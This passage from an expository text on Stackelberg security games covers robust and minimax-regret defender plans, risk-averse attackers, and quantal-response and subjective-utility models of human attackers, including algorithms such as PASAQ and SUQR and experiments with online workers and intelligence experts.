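If the attacker always picks the target he thinks is best, L(c) rules out only targets that cannot be best under any permitted errors. A *monotonic* attacker can make mistakes, but is never more likely to attack a worse target than a better one. In the four-target example, he would attack the three tied targets with equal probability. The original plan's average payoff against him is at worst −3.96, which occurs when he never attacks target 4.

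The full mixed-integer program, URAC, handles all these uncertainties together but took 85 seconds for nine targets. For attackers who always choose the target that looks best, a faster algorithm, δ-ORAC, extends the interval method's binary search to execution and observation errors. With 320 targets, δ-ORAC took 0.05 seconds, while the fast version of RECON took 144 seconds.

Combining the uncertainties also improved the guarantees. In games with 80 targets and errors in payoffs, execution and observation, δ-ORAC guaranteed −2.06 on average. RECON and the interval method guaranteed −2.82 and −2.83, even after Nguyen and colleagues tuned both methods' settings.

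### Regret and risk

A worst-case plan can focus on a situation in which the defender would do badly whatever she did. A minimax-regret plan instead minimises her largest possible *regret*, the gap between her payoff and the best she could have achieved had she known the attacker's true payoffs.

In the four-target example, suppose an unguarded attack on target 2 is worth either 8 or 8.5 to the attacker. The original plan has zero regret in the first case, but 2.42 in the second because the attacker switches to target 2. The interval plan has regrets of 0.30 and 0.25. Computing a minimax-regret plan is harder than checking these two cases, because every possible set of payoffs has its own optimal plan. One approach starts with a few sets of payoffs and repeatedly adds the set for which the current plan has the most regret.

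Some uncertainty remains even when both sides know the game. Weather could decide whether an attack succeeds, for instance, and the two sides may differ in how much risk they will accept. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, lets each player evaluate a random payoff according to their own attitude to risk. The main example is *entropic utility*:

U(X) = −(1/θ) · log(Σₖ pₖ · e^(−θXₖ))

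The payoff is Xₖ with probability pₖ, and a larger θ gives more weight to bad outcomes. If a payoff is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and θ is 2, its entropic utility is 0.28, below the average of 0.5.

A risk-averse attacker can strictly prefer to divide his effort. Suppose one site yields 1 in dry weather and 0 in wet weather, while another yields the reverse. Splitting his attacks evenly gives him an average of 0.5 in any weather. The model averages payoffs over the attacker's choices before risk aversion is applied, which is reasonable for a poacher who sets many snares but less so for a terrorist who attacks once. Solving one linear program per target no longer works, because the attacker's best response may be a mixture.

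Sinha proves that computing even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard. In experiments with data from Lobéké National Park, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the defender shifted patrols in response.

### Attackers who make mistakes

People don't reliably choose the target with the highest expected payoff, but they tend to choose better targets more often. The *quantal response* model describes this with the formula

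q(t) = e^(λ·A(t, c)) / Σₛ e^(λ·A(s, c))

The sum runs over all targets s. If λ is 0, the attacker picks each target with equal probability. As λ increases, he becomes more likely to choose the best one. With λ = 0.76, which researchers estimated from human players, a target worth one unit more than another is about 2.1 times as likely to be attacked.

Against such an attacker, the original plan in the four-target example gives the defender −3.84 instead of −2.82. He chooses each of the three tied targets with probability 0.32 and target 4 with probability 0.04. The defender can improve her payoff to −3.54 with coverage of (0.457, 0.526, 0.017, 0). This plan moves coverage to target 2, where an attack would hurt her most, because she can no longer rely on him to choose target 1.

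This problem is harder to solve because changing one target's coverage changes the probability of an attack on every other target. The defender's expected payoff is

N(c) / Z(c) = Σₜ e^(λ·A(t, c)) · D(t, c) / Σₜ e^(λ·A(t, c))

This function is generally non-convex, so a solver may find only a local optimum. BRQR, the first algorithm for these games, searches from several starting points and keeps the best result.

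Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, avoid optimising the ratio directly. They use binary search to test whether the defender can achieve a given payoff r. Since Z(c) is always positive, she can do so exactly when some coverage vector satisfies

r · Z(c) − N(c) ≤ 0

If each resource covers one target, their algorithm GOSAQ replaces each coverage probability with a new variable:

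y(t) = e^(−λ·(Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t))·cₜ)

This makes the test a convex problem, which GOSAQ can solve efficiently to any chosen accuracy. But if coverage has to come from a list of feasible schedules, the same substitution turns linear constraints into non-convex ones.

PASAQ solves this by leaving coverage as it is and approximating the curved functions e^(−βcₜ) and cₜ · e^(−βcₜ), where β = λ · (Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t)). For each target, it divides the range of cₜ from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and replaces both functions with straight lines over each piece. Binary variables ensure that the pieces fill in order. Each step of the binary search then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which can include scheduling constraints.

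Yang and colleagues prove that PASAQ's error shrinks in proportion to 1/K and the tolerance of the binary search. The bound guarantees little in practice when there are few pieces, because it contains a factor of e^β for the largest β in the game. With λ = 0.76 and payoffs between −10 and 10, this factor can reach about four million. In tests, however, PASAQ nearly matched GOSAQ's payoffs with just over ten pieces. It solved games with 200 targets and 12,000 feasible assignments in less than four minutes, but it needs a complete list of them. PASAQ became the solver for the US Coast Guard's PROTECT system.

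### Experiments with human players

Researchers have tested several of these ideas by asking people to play the attacker. COBRA, an early alternative to the standard optimum, assumes that the attacker may choose any target worth within ε of his best one, and maximises the defender's payoff under the worst of these choices. It also accounts for the conclusions that people draw from limited observations. But it offers no protection if the attacker chooses a target just outside the ε limit.

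Yang reported in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* that new methods based on human behaviour, including BRQR, outperformed the leading earlier method. In *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, Pita, Yang and colleagues then compared BRQR with COBRA when players had limited observations, and judged that BRQR was still potentially the better method.

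A simple robust rule called MATCH later beat BRQR in a study with more than 100 sets of payoffs. MATCH requires that when the attacker loses something by making a mistake, the defender's loss is at most β times as large, where β is now a number that she chooses. It does not predict how often people make mistakes. MATCH did better with β set to 1, even after the researchers re-estimated λ for BRQR from a large amount of data.

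The four-target example suggests why such a rule can work well. The table compares the defender's payoffs under four plans. The middle column shows the defender's worst-case payoff if each of the attacker's uncovered payoffs may be off by 0.5.

| Plan | Coverage | Attacker as assumed | Worst case with payoff errors | Quantal response, λ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original optimum | 0.529, 0.412, 0.059, 0 | −2.82 | −5.29 | −3.84 |
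| Interval plan | 0.479, 0.419, 0.102, 0 | −3.13 | −3.13 | −3.75 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.462, 0.494, 0.044, 0 | −3.23 | −3.82 | −3.56 |
| Quantal response plan | 0.457, 0.526, 0.017, 0 | −3.26 | −3.93 | −3.54 |

Although MATCH does not use λ, its plan comes within 0.02 of the best plan against a quantal-response attacker. Both plans give extra protection to target 2, where a mistake by the attacker would lower the attacker's payoff only a little but the defender's a lot.

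Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, asked whether a better model of human choice could beat MATCH. Their model, SUQR, keeps the quantal response formula but replaces expected payoff with a *subjective utility*:

Û(t) = w₁ · cₜ + w₂ · Aᵘ(t) + w₃ · Aᶜ(t)

This formula adds coverage and payoffs together, whereas expected payoff multiplies them. The weights estimated from 33 people's choices in ten games are −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Raising coverage by ten percentage points therefore deters players as much as cutting the reward for a successful attack by about 2.7, however valuable the target is.

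With these weights, SUQR predicts that 57 per cent of attacks under the original plan in the four-target example would fall on target 3 and 34 per cent on target 4, because both have little or no coverage. The standard model predicts no attacks on target 4. In a separate test with 100 sets of payoffs, SUQR's predictions were statistically compatible with players' choices in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary quantal response.

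In the main experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. Most were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who received $1 plus a bonus based on their results. The standard game had eight targets, like the terminals at Los Angeles airport, and three guards. Players saw the payoffs and the exact coverage probabilities. The researchers used 22 sets of payoffs and compared the defender's average results.

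The table counts how often SU-BRQR, the solver based on SUQR, did significantly better or worse than the other method.

| Players and game | Compared with | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH with subjective utility and tuned β | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | DOBSS | 19 | 3 | 0 |
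| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They played somewhat more rationally than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. But SU-BRQR still gave the defender a higher average payoff than the standard optimum from DOBSS in all 22 games. Its advantage over MATCH was much less clear, possibly because its weights came from ordinary players. New weights did improve its results in the larger game.

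The researchers chose payoffs that would make the methods recommend different plans, so the differences would probably be smaller in typical games. Players also saw the exact coverage and risked only a small bonus. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people depart from the standard model, but weaker evidence about how a terrorist who has spent months watching an airport would choose a target.

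### Learning from repeated attacks

When attacks are frequent, as in poaching or fare evasion, the defender can learn the attacker's preferences by changing her coverage and seeing how he responds. With two targets and one resource, he switches from target 1 to target 2 once coverage of target 1 passes a certain level. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time halves it, so she can find this level to within ε after about log₂(1/ε) attacks, or about ten for ε = 0.001. With more targets, she first has to discover which ones he might choose. If a share v of her possible plans would lead him to a given target, trying plans at random takes 1/v attacks on average to reveal it. These estimates assume that he always chooses the target that is best for him at the time. An attacker who knows that she is learning could mislead her by choosing a worse target now to get weaker coverage later.
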